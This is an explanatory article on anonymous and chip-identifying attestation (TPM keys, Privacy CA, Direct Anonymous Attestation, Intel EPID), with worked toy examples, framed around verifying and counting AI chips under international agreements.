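# Anonymous and chip-identifying attestation for verifying AI hardware

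## What chip attestation proves, and four questions a verifier may ask

Attestation lets a computer chip prove to a distant party what it is and what software it runs. The chip signs a short statement about itself, and a verifier elsewhere checks the signature. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how such systems fit together, lists some ordinary uses. A bank might refuse to deal with a machine that cannot show it is in a good state. A company that ships a machine-learning model inside its products might withhold the decryption key until the device has passed a check. States that agreed to limit AI would have a less ordinary use for attestation, since each side would want evidence of how many AI chips the other has.

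Some chips sign with a chip-unique key, a signing key that no other chip holds, so each signature identifies the chip that made it. Others sign anonymously as members of a large group, which protects whoever uses the chip. Chip-unique keys let an inspector, a party with authority under a law or agreement to account for chips, count chips and track each one.

### A key, a challenge and a certificate

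Both kinds of attestation depend on digital signatures. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signer produces signatures with a secret private key, and others check them with a matching public key, which anyone may know. Each signature depends on both the message and the private key, so the check fails if someone alters the message after it is signed.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes Schnorr's signature scheme, one of the simplest ways for a verifier to confirm that a signer knows a secret without learning the secret. The private key is a number x. The public key is y = g^x, where g is a fixed public number and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed prime. Computing y from x is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute x from y when the numbers are large enough. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random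 number r and computes t = g^r. A hash function, which scrambles any input into a number of fixed length, then turns g, y, t and m into a number c. The signer computes s = r − cx, and the signature is the pair (s, c). The verifier computes g^s · y^c, which equals g^r because the terms in x cancel, and checks that hashing this value with g, y and m gives c again.

Toy numbers make it concrete. Let the prime be 23 and g be 2, whose powers repeat every 11 steps. If x is 3, the public key is 8. Suppose r is 5, which makes t equal to 9, and suppose the hash happens to come out as 4. Then s is 5 − 12 = −7, or 4 once exponents wrap round at 11. The verifier computes 2^4 · 8^4, takes the remainder and gets 9, as it should. (With numbers this small anyone could find x by trial, of course.)

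Attestation uses such a signature in three stages, which *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) calls challenge, attest and verify. The verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before. The chip gathers measurements, which are hashes of the code the machine has loaded, and signs them together with the nonce. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the measurements with values it knows to be good. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip on the motherboard of many computers, stores the measurements in 24 registers. Its signed report is called a quote (*PRA-TLS*, 2026).

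The nonce stops an operator from recording a clean report and replaying it later, when different software is running. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that it proves only that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the challenge. The measurements in the report may be older, for instance if the machine took them at startup.

A valid signature shows only that somebody holds a certain private key, and any laptop can generate a key pair and sign a claim to be an AI accelerator. The verifier therefore also needs a certificate, a second statement signed by an issuer, usually the chipmaker. The issuer vouches that a given public key belongs to hardware it built and that the matching private key exists only inside that hardware. The verifier then needs to know and trust only the chipmaker's key in advance.

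The relying party is the one that acts on the result, such as a cloud customer deciding whether to upload data. It may check the evidence itself or leave that to a separate verifier. Either way, its conclusion that a chip of this make signed this report after the challenge assumes that the chipmaker certified only real chips and that nobody has extracted the key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the key's protection or the factory process that installs it can forge evidence.

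### A data centre that declares 10,000 chips

Suppose that the owner of a data centre declares 10,000 AI chips under an agreement, and that a verifier sends challenges over the network to check the declaration. Signatures come back. The verifier may want to know four different things about them:

1. Is the signer genuine, or is software imitating a chip?
2. Has the verifier seen this signer before?
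3. How many distinct chips are there? Ten thousand valid signatures may come from 10,000 chips, or from one chip that signed 10,000 times.
4. Which chip is this? The verifier needs to know if it wants to match the signer to an entry in a chip registry, a list of individual chips with their owners and locations.

A customer who rents computing time often needs to know only that the chip is genuine, but other verifiers need more. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. The company wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer, so it needs information specific to each device. Compute accounting, the work of establishing how many AI chips a party has, where they are and how much computing they did, requires at least a count of the chips.

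A verifier could count chips without learning which chip is which if each chip showed it a stable pseudonym. Counting still requires giving up some privacy, specifically full unlinkability, which people often confuse with anonymity. A scheme offers anonymity if a signature does not reveal which chip made it, and unlinkability if nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same chip. The verifier can count chips that stay anonymous, but not if their signatures are fully unlinkable, because it then cannot tell from the signatures alone whether they came from 10,000 chips or one.

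### The Pentium III serial number

Chipmakers had reason to care about unlinkability well before anyone proposed counting AI chips. In January 1999, Intel announced that every Pentium III processor would carry a unique serial number that websites could read. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared it to a Social Security number in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999). Every website would see the same number, unlike a cookie, which is meaningless to sites other than the one that set it. Privacy groups launched a boycott on 25 January. The same day, CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported that Intel had backed down and would leave the feature off by default instead of on.

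Intel's next chip, Willamette, had no serial number. McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, quoted an unnamed Intel source who said that the gains could not outweigh the "bad rep" and that the company had also left out support for hardware digital certificates. Intel officially said that privacy played no part in the decision, according to The Register (2000).

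The number would have made poor evidence anyway. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, explained that a distant website must rely on software to report the number, and a patched operating system can report any number. Because the serial number wasn't signed, dishonest users could fake it, and it exposed only honest users. Schneier saw one good use for it, tracing stolen processors, but doubted that computers were dangerous enough to need individual tracking, like handguns and cars. Anyone who proposes a registry of AI chips is claiming that this one class of hardware is dangerous enough.

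### A certificate for each chip, or one key for all of them

The obvious fix for a forgeable serial number is to give each chip its own key and certificate. Every TPM already has such a key, called the endorsement key. Its private half stays inside the module, and the manufacturer can certify its public half. If TPMs attested directly with this key, a verifier could answer all four questions. In the data centre, 10,000 fresh signatures under 10,000 certified keys would mean 10,000 chips, and a thief who extracted one key could impersonate only one of them. The issuer could then revoke that key, so that verifiers reject its signatures, without affecting the other 9,999.

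Attestation creates a privacy problem when the chip is in somebody's laptop. Every party that checks the endorsement key sees the same public key, so all of the user's transactions become linkable to each other, as Camenisch notes. This is the Pentium III problem again, but worse because the identifier is now hard to fake. mjg59 points out in *A short introduction to TPMs* that any two sites performing attestation could compare records.

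At the opposite extreme, the manufacturer could load the same private key into every chip. The signatures would then look alike, so a verifier could not link them to a particular chip or user. Camenisch says this design "would never work in practice". If a thief extracts the key from one chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer distinguish real chips from fake ones. The issuer also cannot revoke the stolen key without revoking every real chip, because they all share it.

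FIDO2, a standard for logging in with a security device instead of a password, has an attestation mode in which manufacturers put the same key in every device in a batch of at least 100,000. In *To attest or not to attest, this is the question*, Bindel, Gama and colleagues formally analysed the standard's attestation modes and found that, of the existing modes they examined, only this one met their definitions of both secure login and unlinkability. The shared key therefore works until it leaks. A leak affects only one batch, but every server then has to stop trusting that batch's key, and owners have to replace their devices.

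A batch of that size would contain ten times as many chips as the declared data centre. Even if the key were secure, the verifier would learn only that some chip in the batch had signed. One chip could therefore answer all 10,000 challenges, and so could a laptop if the key had been stolen.

### The Privacy CA

The TPM's designers wanted a chip that could show many parties it was genuine without giving any two of them the same identifier. They also wanted the theft of one chip not to compromise the others. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specification, first tried to achieve this with an intermediary called a privacy certification authority, or Privacy CA.

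In the procedure Camenisch describes, the Privacy CA holds a list of the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs. To prove to a verifier that it is valid, a TPM generates a second key pair, the attestation identity key, and sends the public half to the Privacy CA, authenticating it with the endorsement key. If the endorsement key is on the list, the Privacy CA issues a certificate for the new key. The TPM passes this certificate to the verifier and signs with the attestation identity key from then on. The verifier never sees the endorsement key, and a user who wants two transactions to stay unlinkable can get a new attestation identity key for each.

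The Privacy CA can also deal with stolen keys. If an extracted endorsement key is published, the Privacy CA computes the matching public key and removes it from the list. If the thief keeps the key secret but uses it heavily, the Privacy CA may notice an implausible number of requests under that key and start refusing them. The threshold depends on the application, and Camenisch leaves it to risk-management policy.

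The weaknesses all come from the Privacy CA. It takes part in every transaction for which the user wants a fresh key, so it must be online and highly available, yet as secure as an ordinary certification authority that normally works offline. It also knows which endorsement key is behind each certificate, so if it colludes with a verifier or its records leak, the verifier can identify the TPM. The verifier has to trust it too, since a careless or corrupt Privacy CA could certify keys that no TPM holds. In *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, Camenisch thought these trust relationships were a more severe problem than availability, because it was not clear who would provide such a service.

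Google eventually introduced a service for phones that works much like a Privacy CA. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes the service, which was optional in Android 12 and mandatory in Android 13. Each phone generates its own permanent key pair, and the manufacturer uploads the public key to Google. The phone later uses the private key to request certificates for temporary attestation keys, which generally last up to two months, and each app receives a different one. The phone stores a supply of certificates so that it does not have to contact Google for every transaction. To guard against collusion, Google splits its servers so that the one that checks the phone's permanent key does not see the attestation keys. This is an improvement, but both servers belong to Google, and users have to trust Google to keep them separate. *ESAU* (2026) still describes the older arrangement,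 in which TPM owners obtain their attestation identity keys through a third-party privacy authority.

In a data centre, a Privacy CA would assure the verifier that each signer is genuine, but little else. One chip could request certificates for many attestation identity keys and present each key as a separate chip. The Privacy CA would see a single endorsement key behind them, and its limit on requests might catch the trick, but the verifier could not detect it alone. Camenisch treats disclosure of the Privacy CA's records as a leak, but an inspector with a right to those records could use them to count and identify the chips.

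Group signatures could remove the need for the go-between. *Foundations of Group Signatures* formalises a setting in which each member signs with its own secret key, and a verifier can check any member's signature with a single group public key. The verifier learns that a member signed, but not which one. The chipmaker would admit each chip to the group once and take no part in later transactions. A thief who broke open one chip would get only that chip's key, but verifiers would still need a way to recognise signatures made with it, since all members' signatures are designed to look alike. In their original form, group signatures let a designated party find out which member signed, which is called opening the signature. The Trusted Computing Group chose Direct Anonymous Attestation, a scheme that doesn't allow opening, in which each chip attaches to its signature a tag computed from its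 secret.

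## Direct Anonymous Attestation in the TPM

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) in 2004, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it for version 1.2 of the TPM specification. A TPM picks a secret number f, and the issuer signs f once without seeing it. The TPM keeps this signature as its certificate and can convince any verifier that it holds a certificate on some secret, without revealing either. The TPM also attaches a tag, K = B^f, which lets verifiers recognise a secret extracted from a chip.

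To do this the TPM uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and gives away nothing else.

### Schnorr's protocol as a zero-knowledge proof

Camenisch builds the whole scheme from variations on one small protocol, the interactive form of Schnorr's signature. In this protocol, the verifier picks the number c at random only after the prover has sent its first message, whereas in the signature a hash function produces c.

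This example uses the prime 23 again, with exponents that wrap round at 11. The base B is 3 and the chip's secret f is 4. K is the remainder when 3^4 = 81 is divided by 23, which is 12. The verifier has B and K and needs evidence that the chip holds f.

1. The chip picks a random number r, say 7, and sends t = 3^7, which leaves 2.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c, say 2.
3. The chip answers with s = r − cf = 7 − 8 = −1, or 10 after wrapping.
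4. The verifier computes 3^10 · 12^2, gets 2, and accepts.

This is convincing because anyone who can answer two different challenges after sending the same t can also work out the secret. If the verifier had sent 3 as its challenge instead, the chip would have answered 7 − 12 = −5, or 6 after wrapping. The two answers, 10 and 6, differ by 4, which is f. Somebody who doesn't know the secret can therefore prepare for one challenge at most, and has to guess it in advance. The chance of guessing correctly is one in 11 here and about one in 2^160 with the hash length that Camenisch suggests.

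The verifier learns nothing about f, because it could have written down the whole exchange alone. It could pick c = 2 and s = 10 first and then compute t = 3^10 · 12^2 = 2. These are the same three numbers as in the real run. Only the order differs, and a transcript doesn't record the order in which somebody chose the numbers. (Strictly, this argument covers a verifier that picks its challenges at random. A verifier that picks them cunningly calls for a more elaborate version.)

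The chip can also use the protocol to prove that two numbers hide the same exponent. It uses one r for both, the verifier sends one challenge, and a single answer has to pass both checks. Suppose the second number is 18, the remainder of 13^4. Along with its first t, the chip sends 9, the remainder of 13^7. The same answer, 10, passes the second check because 13^10 · 18^2 also leaves 9. DAA needs this proof to tie the tag to the certificate. Otherwise a thief could use a stolen certificate and compute the tag from some other number.

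### Setup and joining

The issuer starts by multiplying two large secret primes to get a public number n, which is 2,048 bits long in Camenisch's suggested sizes. It also publishes three more numbers, R, S and Z, and a proof that it formed them properly, because badly formed numbers could undermine the users' anonymity. A certificate on f consists of three numbers A, e and v that satisfy

A^e · R^f · S^v = Z,

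where both sides are remainders after division by n. Anyone who has the numbers can check the equation. Producing A for a given f means taking an e-th root, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that without the two primes. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya designed this signature so that a signer can sign a value it doesn't know, and so that the holder can later prove possession efficiently.

A TPM then joins the group as follows.

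1. The TPM picks f and a random number v′, and sends the issuer U = R^f · S^v′. The second factor masks f.
2. It also sends a tag computed from f and a base that belongs to the issuer, with a zero-knowledge proof that the same f is inside U and the tag.
3. The issuer encrypts a random number with the TPM's public endorsement key. Only that TPM can decrypt it. The TPM returns a hash of U and the decrypted number, so the issuer knows that U came from a genuine chip.
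4. The issuer compares the tag with those of known stolen secrets, and with the tags that this TPM has used before, so that one chip cannot collect an unlimited number of certificates.
5. The issuer picks a prime e and a random number v″, computes A as the e-th root of Z / (U · S^v″), and sends back all three. The TPM adds v′ and v″ to get v.

As a small example, let n = 77, R = 25, S = 4 and Z = 36. The chip with f = 4 picks v′ = 2 and sends U = 25^4 · 4^2 mod 77 = 64. A chip with f = 7 and v′ = 5 would also have sent 64, so U alone doesn't reveal f. The issuer picks e = 7 and v″ = 4. It knows that 77 = 7 × 11, which lets it find the seventh root it needs, 37. The certificate is A = 37, e = 7 and v = 2 + 4 = 6, and 37^7 · 25^4 · 4^6 mod 77 equals 36, the value of Z.

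In the real scheme, the TPM splits f into two 104-bit pieces so that the issuer can use shorter primes. The security argument fails if the issuer runs the joining protocol with many TPMs at once. Stronger joining protocols exist, but they would have needed much more code inside the TPM, so the designers settled for batches of perhaps 20 to 30 TPMs.

### Signing

If the TPM sent the same A to every verifier, A would identify it just as a serial number would. But anyone can turn a certificate into another valid one on the same f by dividing A by S and adding e to v. In the toy case, A becomes 67 and v becomes 13, and the certificate equation still gives 36. The machine does this a random number of times before each signature, so the verifier receives a value of A that looks random and matches none it has received before.

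The machine keeps e, v and f secret. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows values satisfying the certificate equation, and that the f in the certificate is the same as the f in the tag. The proof follows the Schnorr pattern, except that the machine can't reduce its answers modulo the group order, because only the issuer knows the order of the group modulo n. The machine instead uses random numbers long enough to hide the secrets.

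A hash replaces the verifier's challenge, as in Schnorr's signature, and its inputs include the verifier's nonce and the message, which is often a fresh attestation identity key. The DAA signature thus replaces the Privacy CA's certificate, and no third party has to be online.

### Random and named bases

How much a tag reveals depends on where the base B comes from. The platform can pick B at random for every signature, or derive it by hashing a name that the verifier supplies. The verifier decides which kind it will accept. Suppose that a bank's name gives the base 3 and a shop's name gives the base 9. Two chips then produce these tags:

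| | Bank's base, 3 | Shop's base, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with f = 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Chip with f = 7 | 2 | 4 |

The bank sees the tag 12 whenever the first chip returns, so it can recognise the chip without knowing which one it is. The shop sees 6, which the bank should not be able to link to 12. With a random base, even the bank would see a new tag each time. To link two such tags, it would have to decide whether two pairs of numbers share an exponent. This is the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it at the sizes DAA uses.

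With these toy bases, however, the two businesses could match up their customers. The shop's base is the square of the bank's, so each chip's tag at the shop is the square of its tag at the bank (12^2 leaves a remainder of 6, and 2^2 is 4). Hashing a name into a base prevents this, because nobody can then find such a relation between two bases.

Linkability can be partial. A verifier that changes its base name every day can link a chip's visits within a day but not across days. Two verifiers that share a base name can link a chip's visits to both. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015), in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, point out that a user's machine can't store every base name it has used, so it may allow linking by accident. They recommend building each base name from facts such as the service's web address and a start and end date, so that the machine can tell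 what linking it would allow.

A verifier that sends one base name to 10,000 machines could count the distinct tags that come back. The tags correspond to secrets rather than chips, however, and one TPM can hold several secrets. In the scheme that Smyth and colleagues describe, the TPM computes each secret, f, from an internal seed, the issuer's long-term key and a counter that the host computer chooses. The count of chips is right only if the issuer gives each chip a single certificate. A dishonest issuer could supply a new certificate for every signature, and then no two signatures would link.

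### Catching a stolen secret

Suppose a thief breaks open the second chip and publishes its secret, f = 7. Verifiers add 7 to a blacklist. When a signature arrives with base 3 and tag 2, the verifier computes 3^7, gets 2, and rejects it. This check works for both random and named bases and takes one exponentiation per blacklisted secret. Camenisch expects the list to be short. No authority needs to vouch for the list, because whoever publishes f can also publish the rest of the certificate, which lets anyone check that the secret was real. A verifier that kept old signatures can use the same calculation to identify every one that the chip made.

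Perhaps more often, the thief sells access to the secret or loads it into thousands of fake TPMs without publishing it. A verifier that uses a named base would see the same tag far too often and could refuse it. Camenisch lets each verifier set the threshold. If verifiers accept random bases, the tags never repeat, so this test fails and a thief who never publishes the secret escapes both tests. Intel's later scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, narrows this gap with signature-based revocation, which blocks a chip using a signature it has made.

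Camenisch also proposed a way to keep the second test while losing less privacy. The machine first shows a tag under a long-lived named base to a party that only checks how often tags recur. If the tag passes, that party issues a one-time credential bound to the TPM. The machine then uses the credential at the actual service, with a random base. The service gets assurance about stolen keys but cannot build a profile of the user from repeated visits. The scheme requires an extra party and an extra exchange.

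### No opening, and a divided workload

Camenisch does not explicitly say why DAA leaves out opening, but the complaint about the Privacy CA suggests a reason: a party that could open signatures would be as able to identify TPMs as the Privacy CA is. DAA instead uses the tag to find misbehaving chips, which works only after a chip's secret has leaked or when the same tag appears too often.

Nobody can therefore trace a signature back to an intact TPM. The issuer's records show which endorsement keys joined, but they should contain nothing that links a key to a later signature. However, Camenisch notes that a certificate can carry extra attributes. If one of them were the user's identity, the user could send it to the verifier encrypted for a third party, who could decrypt it in cases of abuse.

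Such additions are possible because much of the protocol runs outside the TPM. A TPM is a small, slow chip, so the designers gave it only the steps that stop a computer from signing without it. The TPM keeps f and v and computes the tag and its share of the proof. The host (the rest of the computer) keeps A and e, disguises A before each signature and completes the proof. A corrupt host therefore cannot forge a signature alone, but it can remove the user's anonymity. The designers accepted this because a corrupt host could do so anyway by adding an identifier to every message it sends. Once the user removes the corrupt software, later signatures are anonymous again.

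### A privacy flaw in the original scheme

Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, argued that this division put an unnecessarily large burden on the host, and that corrupt administrators could exploit it to violate privacy. The privacy problem came from the tag that the TPM sends when it joins. In the version they analysed, the host made the base for each issuer or verifier by hashing a 0 together with that party's name. If an issuer and a verifier used the same name, their bases matched, and so did the TPM's tags for the two.

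In the toy example, the first chip would show the issuer the tag 12 while authenticating with its endorsement key. If 12 later appeared in a supposedly anonymous signature, the issuer would know which chip had made it. An issuer and a verifier could agree to share a name for this purpose, or one organisation could fill both roles without intending to identify chips. An eavesdropper could also identify the chip if it saw the public endorsement key during joining. Smyth and colleagues thought the key was likely to be visible because the protocol doesn't say how the issuer learns it.

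The repair is to hash a 1 instead of a 0 when making a verifier's base. The host does that hashing, so no TPM needed replacing. Smyth and colleagues tested both versions with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols. It found the attack on the original scheme in 39 seconds and verified in 26 seconds that the repaired scheme met their definition of privacy, even with a malicious issuer. Their model treats the underlying cryptography as perfect, so the result rules out mistakes in the protocol's logic but not weaknesses in the mathematics or the code.

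Even the repaired scheme hides a chip only among others that use the same public issuer parameters, a point Smyth and colleagues credit to Rudolph. If an issuer secretly gave one chip its own parameters, that chip would have no others to hide among.

### Elliptic curves and the faults in TPM 2.0

The original scheme needs long numbers because it uses the same mathematics as RSA encryption. *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) moved it to elliptic curves, where keys and signatures can be much shorter for similar security. The Trusted Computing Group later did the same in TPM 2.0. A TPM 2.0 chip computes little more than a Schnorr proof about its secret, and the host builds that proof into a full DAA signature, so the same chip can support several DAA schemes.

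In 2017, however, *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, described serious faults in this design, some of which other researchers had already found. One fault let the host use the TPM to raise almost any number it chose to the power f. The TPM did not return the result directly, but the host could calculate it from the TPM's part of a proof. By feeding each result back in, the host could obtain powers with exponents f, f^2, f^3 and so on, which make f easier to find. This would reduce the security of a 256-bit curve of the type in question from the expected 128 bits to 85, so an attacker would need about nine trillion times less work.

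The fault also broke forward anonymity, the property that a later break-in doesn't reveal which computer made earlier signatures. An attacker who took over a computer could take the base from any earlier anonymous signature, get the TPM to raise it to the power f, and compare the result with the tag. A match would show that this computer had made the signature.

Camenisch and colleagues fixed the flaw by having the TPM compute the base itself, by hashing a string from the host. The host can still choose the string, but it can't make the string hash to a number it has chosen. TPM 2.0 already computed named bases this way, but it also accepted a second base from the host without hashing.

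Another fault was an error in the published proof that a host couldn't get a signature on a message the TPM had never approved. Earlier researchers had proposed a repair in which the TPM mixes a random number into the final hash. That makes a proof possible, but the random number then appears in the signature, and a doctored TPM could use it to leak the chip's identity or even its secret key. Camenisch and colleagues have the TPM first commit to its number by sending a hash of it. The host then picks a second number, and the signature uses a combination of the two that neither side can control.

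They also let the host add its own secret to the TPM's, so that users stay anonymous even if the chip is malicious. Earlier versions of DAA had required users to trust the chip to keep them anonymous. By the time the paper appeared, the Trusted Computing Group had accepted some of the changes for its next revision and was still reviewing the others.

### How far DAA spread

TPM 1.2 made support for DAA mandatory, and both the TPM specification and the DAA scheme became international standards. Smyth and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 million computers contained a TPM 1.2, but also a claim that users had turned on only 5% of them, or about 25 million. They suspected that far fewer were in active use. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledged that requiring users to opt in had held the technology back. These figures are old, and they count TPMs, not DAA signatures. A TPM that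 is turned on may never make a DAA signature, so the use of DAA must have been lower still.

Website logins were a second opportunity for DAA to be adopted. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2018) adapted the elliptic-curve version for security keys and similar login devices, and fixed the fault that let a host obtain powers of f. WebAuthn, the web standard for logging in with such devices, also supported it. It gave manufacturers an alternative to loading the same attestation key into a whole batch of devices.

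Hardly anybody adopted ECDAA. In *Remove ECDAA?*, de Water (2020) reported finding no support for it in the source code of Chromium or Firefox, and no sign of it in FIDO's metadata service. Jones (2020) replied that the working group had already decided not to register an identifier for the algorithm, which made it "already unusable". On 27 May 2020, a month after the question came up, the contributor =JeffH (2020) merged a change titled *Remove mentions of ECDAA* into the specification. W3C (2021) published the next edition, Level 2, in April 2021.

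The FIDO Alliance still maintained its own specification, *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022). It omits base names on the grounds that a login device creates a separate key for each website and its attestation should be equally unlinkable. This is the most private setting in DAA, but it also means a website cannot detect a stolen secret by seeing the same tag too often.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, fits DAA into the task force's general model of attestation by adding the role of a DAA issuer. The draft had reached the working group's last call for comments, but the version of 2 March 2026 expired on 3 September. A new version could revive the draft, which is not currently a standard.

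Every TPM still has its endorsement key, which DAA hides from verifiers. The issuer needs this key to tell a real chip from software when the TPM joins a group. Anyone entitled to see the key can also use it to identify the chip. In one of Camenisch's examples, a company's IT department records the public endorsement keys of its new laptops in a database, together with what each user may access, before any laptop joins a DAA group. This gives the company a register of its machines, and the laptops can still sign anonymously.

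## Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID

If verifiers accept random bases, DAA offers no way to revoke a secret key that a thief extracts from a chip and never publishes. In 2007, Ernie Brickell, one of DAA's designers, and Jiangtao Li, both at Intel, introduced Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to close this gap. EPID keeps DAA's anonymous signatures and tags, and adds a way to revoke a stolen key using a single signature made with it, even if the thief never publishes the key.

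Brickell and Li's *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* illustrates the gap with a media-ripping program. A server gives a content key, which unlocks protected films, to any device that proves it is genuine. An attacker breaks open one device, extracts its signing key and uses it to obtain a content key. The attacker then publishes a ripping program containing the content key on the internet, but keeps the signing key secret. Investigators who find the program can extract the content key and look up the signature that the server accepted before issuing it. They still don't have the signing key, and DAA with random bases gives them no way to revoke that key using only the signature.

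A server that used a named base could block the thief's tag, but only for itself, and Brickell and Li (2007) note in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that privacy advocates disliked the linking that named bases allow. The issuer couldn't revoke the key either, even if it learned that someone had broken into a particular TPM, because it knew which chip had joined the group but not that chip's secret.

### Joining and signing

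The 2007 scheme used the same RSA-style mathematics as the original DAA. Brickell and Li later rebuilt it on elliptic curves, which cut the private key from 670 bytes to 129 and the signature from 2,800 bytes to 257, and raised the security level. The newer version relies on a bilinear map, a function e that combines elements of two mathematical groups and satisfies e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab). The map lets someone check how hidden exponents are related without learning them.

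During setup, the issuer picks a secret number γ and publishes w = g2^γ, along with the fixed elements g1, g2, h1 and h2. A chip then joins as follows.

1. The chip picks a secret f and a random number y′, and sends C = h1^f · h2^y′. The second factor masks f, as in DAA.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows f and y′.
3. The issuer picks random numbers x and y″, and computes A = (g1 · C · h2^y″)^(1/(x+γ)), which requires γ.
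4. The issuer sends A, x and y″. The chip adds y′ and y″ to get y, and keeps A, x, y and f as its private key.

If the issuer did this correctly, A^(x+γ) equals g1 · h1^f · h2^y. The chip can't check that directly because it doesn't know γ. But w · g2^x is the same as g2^(x+γ), so the chip can check instead that

e(A, w · g2^x) = e(g1 · h1^f · h2^y, g2).

To sign, the chip picks a random base B and computes its tag, K = B^f. It disguises A by multiplying it by h2^a, for a fresh random a. It then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a certificate satisfying the equation above, and that the certificate and the tag contain the same f. As in DAA, a hash that includes the message replaces the verifier's challenge. DAA splits the signing work between the TPM and its host. Brickell and Li left out this split, so the chip does all the work itself, but they say the split would be easy to restore.

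### Two revocation lists

A revocation manager, which may be the issuer, keeps two lists. The first contains secrets that have leaked. Before adding a secret, the manager checks that the leaked private key satisfies the certificate equation. As with DAA's blacklist, verifiers test each tag against every secret on the list, without involving the signing chip.

The second list contains pairs (Bi, Ki), each the base and tag from a signature that the manager distrusts. In the film example, the manager would list the pair from the signature used to obtain the content key. Only the thief knows the secret behind that pair, so a verifier can't test new signatures on its own. The verifier sends the list to the signer with its challenge, and the signer must prove, for every pair, that Ki is not Bi^f. A signer who holds the stolen key can't prove this for the pair made with that key.

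The manager needs grounds for listing a signature. In *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, a slide presentation on NIST's website, Brickell and Li describe a device that creates a login key pair for a bank and signs a statement that the private key is secure inside the device. If that private key later turns up in malware, the key and the signed statement together are convincing evidence that somebody has reverse-engineered the device.

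To show that it has not been revoked, a chip in the 2007 scheme scrambles each entry with a new random number. Jeudy and Sanders (2026) explain why in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*. If the chip simply revealed Bi^f so that the verifier could see that it differs from Ki, it would send the same value every time it faced the same entry, which would make its signatures linkable.

The toy numbers from the DAA example show how. The prime is 23, and a thief has extracted the secret f = 7. The list contains a pair from one of the thief's signatures, with base 3 and tag 2. An honest chip with f = 4 clears itself like this:

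1. It picks a random number x, say 6. It raises the listed base and tag to this power, which gives U = 3^6 = 16 and V = 2^6 = 18.
2. It raises U to its own secret and gets W = 16^4 = 9.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it used the same x for U and V, and that W contains the same f as the tag on its new signature.
4. The verifier sees that V and W differ, and accepts.

The thief would have to compute W as 16^7, which is 18, the same as V. W would equal V for any other x too. The honest chip picks a new x for its next signature, perhaps 3, and sends 4, 8 and 3 instead of 16, 18 and 9. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a feasible way to tell that the two sets came from one chip.

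Each signature shows that the chip's key is not revoked only under the version of the signature list that the verifier sent. A verifier can test an old signature against newly leaked secrets, but not against a newer signature list. Adding a signature to the list therefore blocks future signatures from the chip that made it, without identifying that chip's past ones. A verifier with an out-of-date list may accept a key that the manager has already revoked.

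The 2007 scheme also had a third list. Each chip gave the issuer a tag when it joined, and the issuer could later add that tag to the list to revoke a member whose identity it knew, such as one that had left the group. The elliptic-curve version has only the first two lists.

Adding EPID's second list to a TPM is a problem because the chip has to compute with bases that somebody else has chosen, which is how a host could weaken the secret in TPM 2.0. Camenisch and colleagues describe a proposal to publish the string behind each base instead of the base, so that the TPM can compute the base itself by hashing the string.

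### The cost of a long list

The list of leaked secrets costs the chip nothing and costs the verifier one exponentiation per entry. The list of signatures is more expensive. In the elliptic-curve version, a chip needs four exponentiations to sign when the list is empty, and three more for each entry. Brickell and Li give times of less than 20 milliseconds for the signature and less than 10 milliseconds for each entry. These figures imply the following upper limits:

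| Signatures on the list | Exponentiations by the chip | Signing time, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 34 | 0.12 seconds |
| 200 | 604 | 2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3,004 | 10 seconds |

A chip can do almost all of this computation before it receives the message, and proving many entries together reduces the computation to two exponentiations per entry. It still grows linearly with the number of entries for every honest chip in the group.

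Signatures also get longer. In the 2007 version, each entry on the list adds 638 bytes (three 1,632-bit numbers and one 208-bit number). A list of 200 entries would add about 128 kilobytes to a signature that is otherwise 2.8 kilobytes. Elliptic-curve numbers are much shorter, but the chip still has to send a proof for every entry.

Brickell and Li arrive at 200 entries by assuming a group of 10,000 members, of which at most 2% get revoked. They suggest keeping groups small to limit the list's length, but a verifier always learns which group a signer belongs to, so members of a smaller group have less anonymity. The issuer can also start a new group once the list gets too long. Each member then proves that it isn't on the old lists and receives a new key. In their slides, Brickell and Li add that members should probably use a base named after the issuer for this proof, because otherwise a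 thief whose stolen key hasn't been discovered could collect any number of new memberships.

Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, part of the documentation for its EPID software, contains some rules with the same purpose. Before listing a signature, the issuer checks whether an already leaked key produced it. If a key leaks later, the issuer removes that key's signatures from the list. EPID signatures are unlinkable by default, so the issuer can't tell whether several entries come from a single chip. The documentation also gives slow signing as a possible reason to revoke and replace an entire group.

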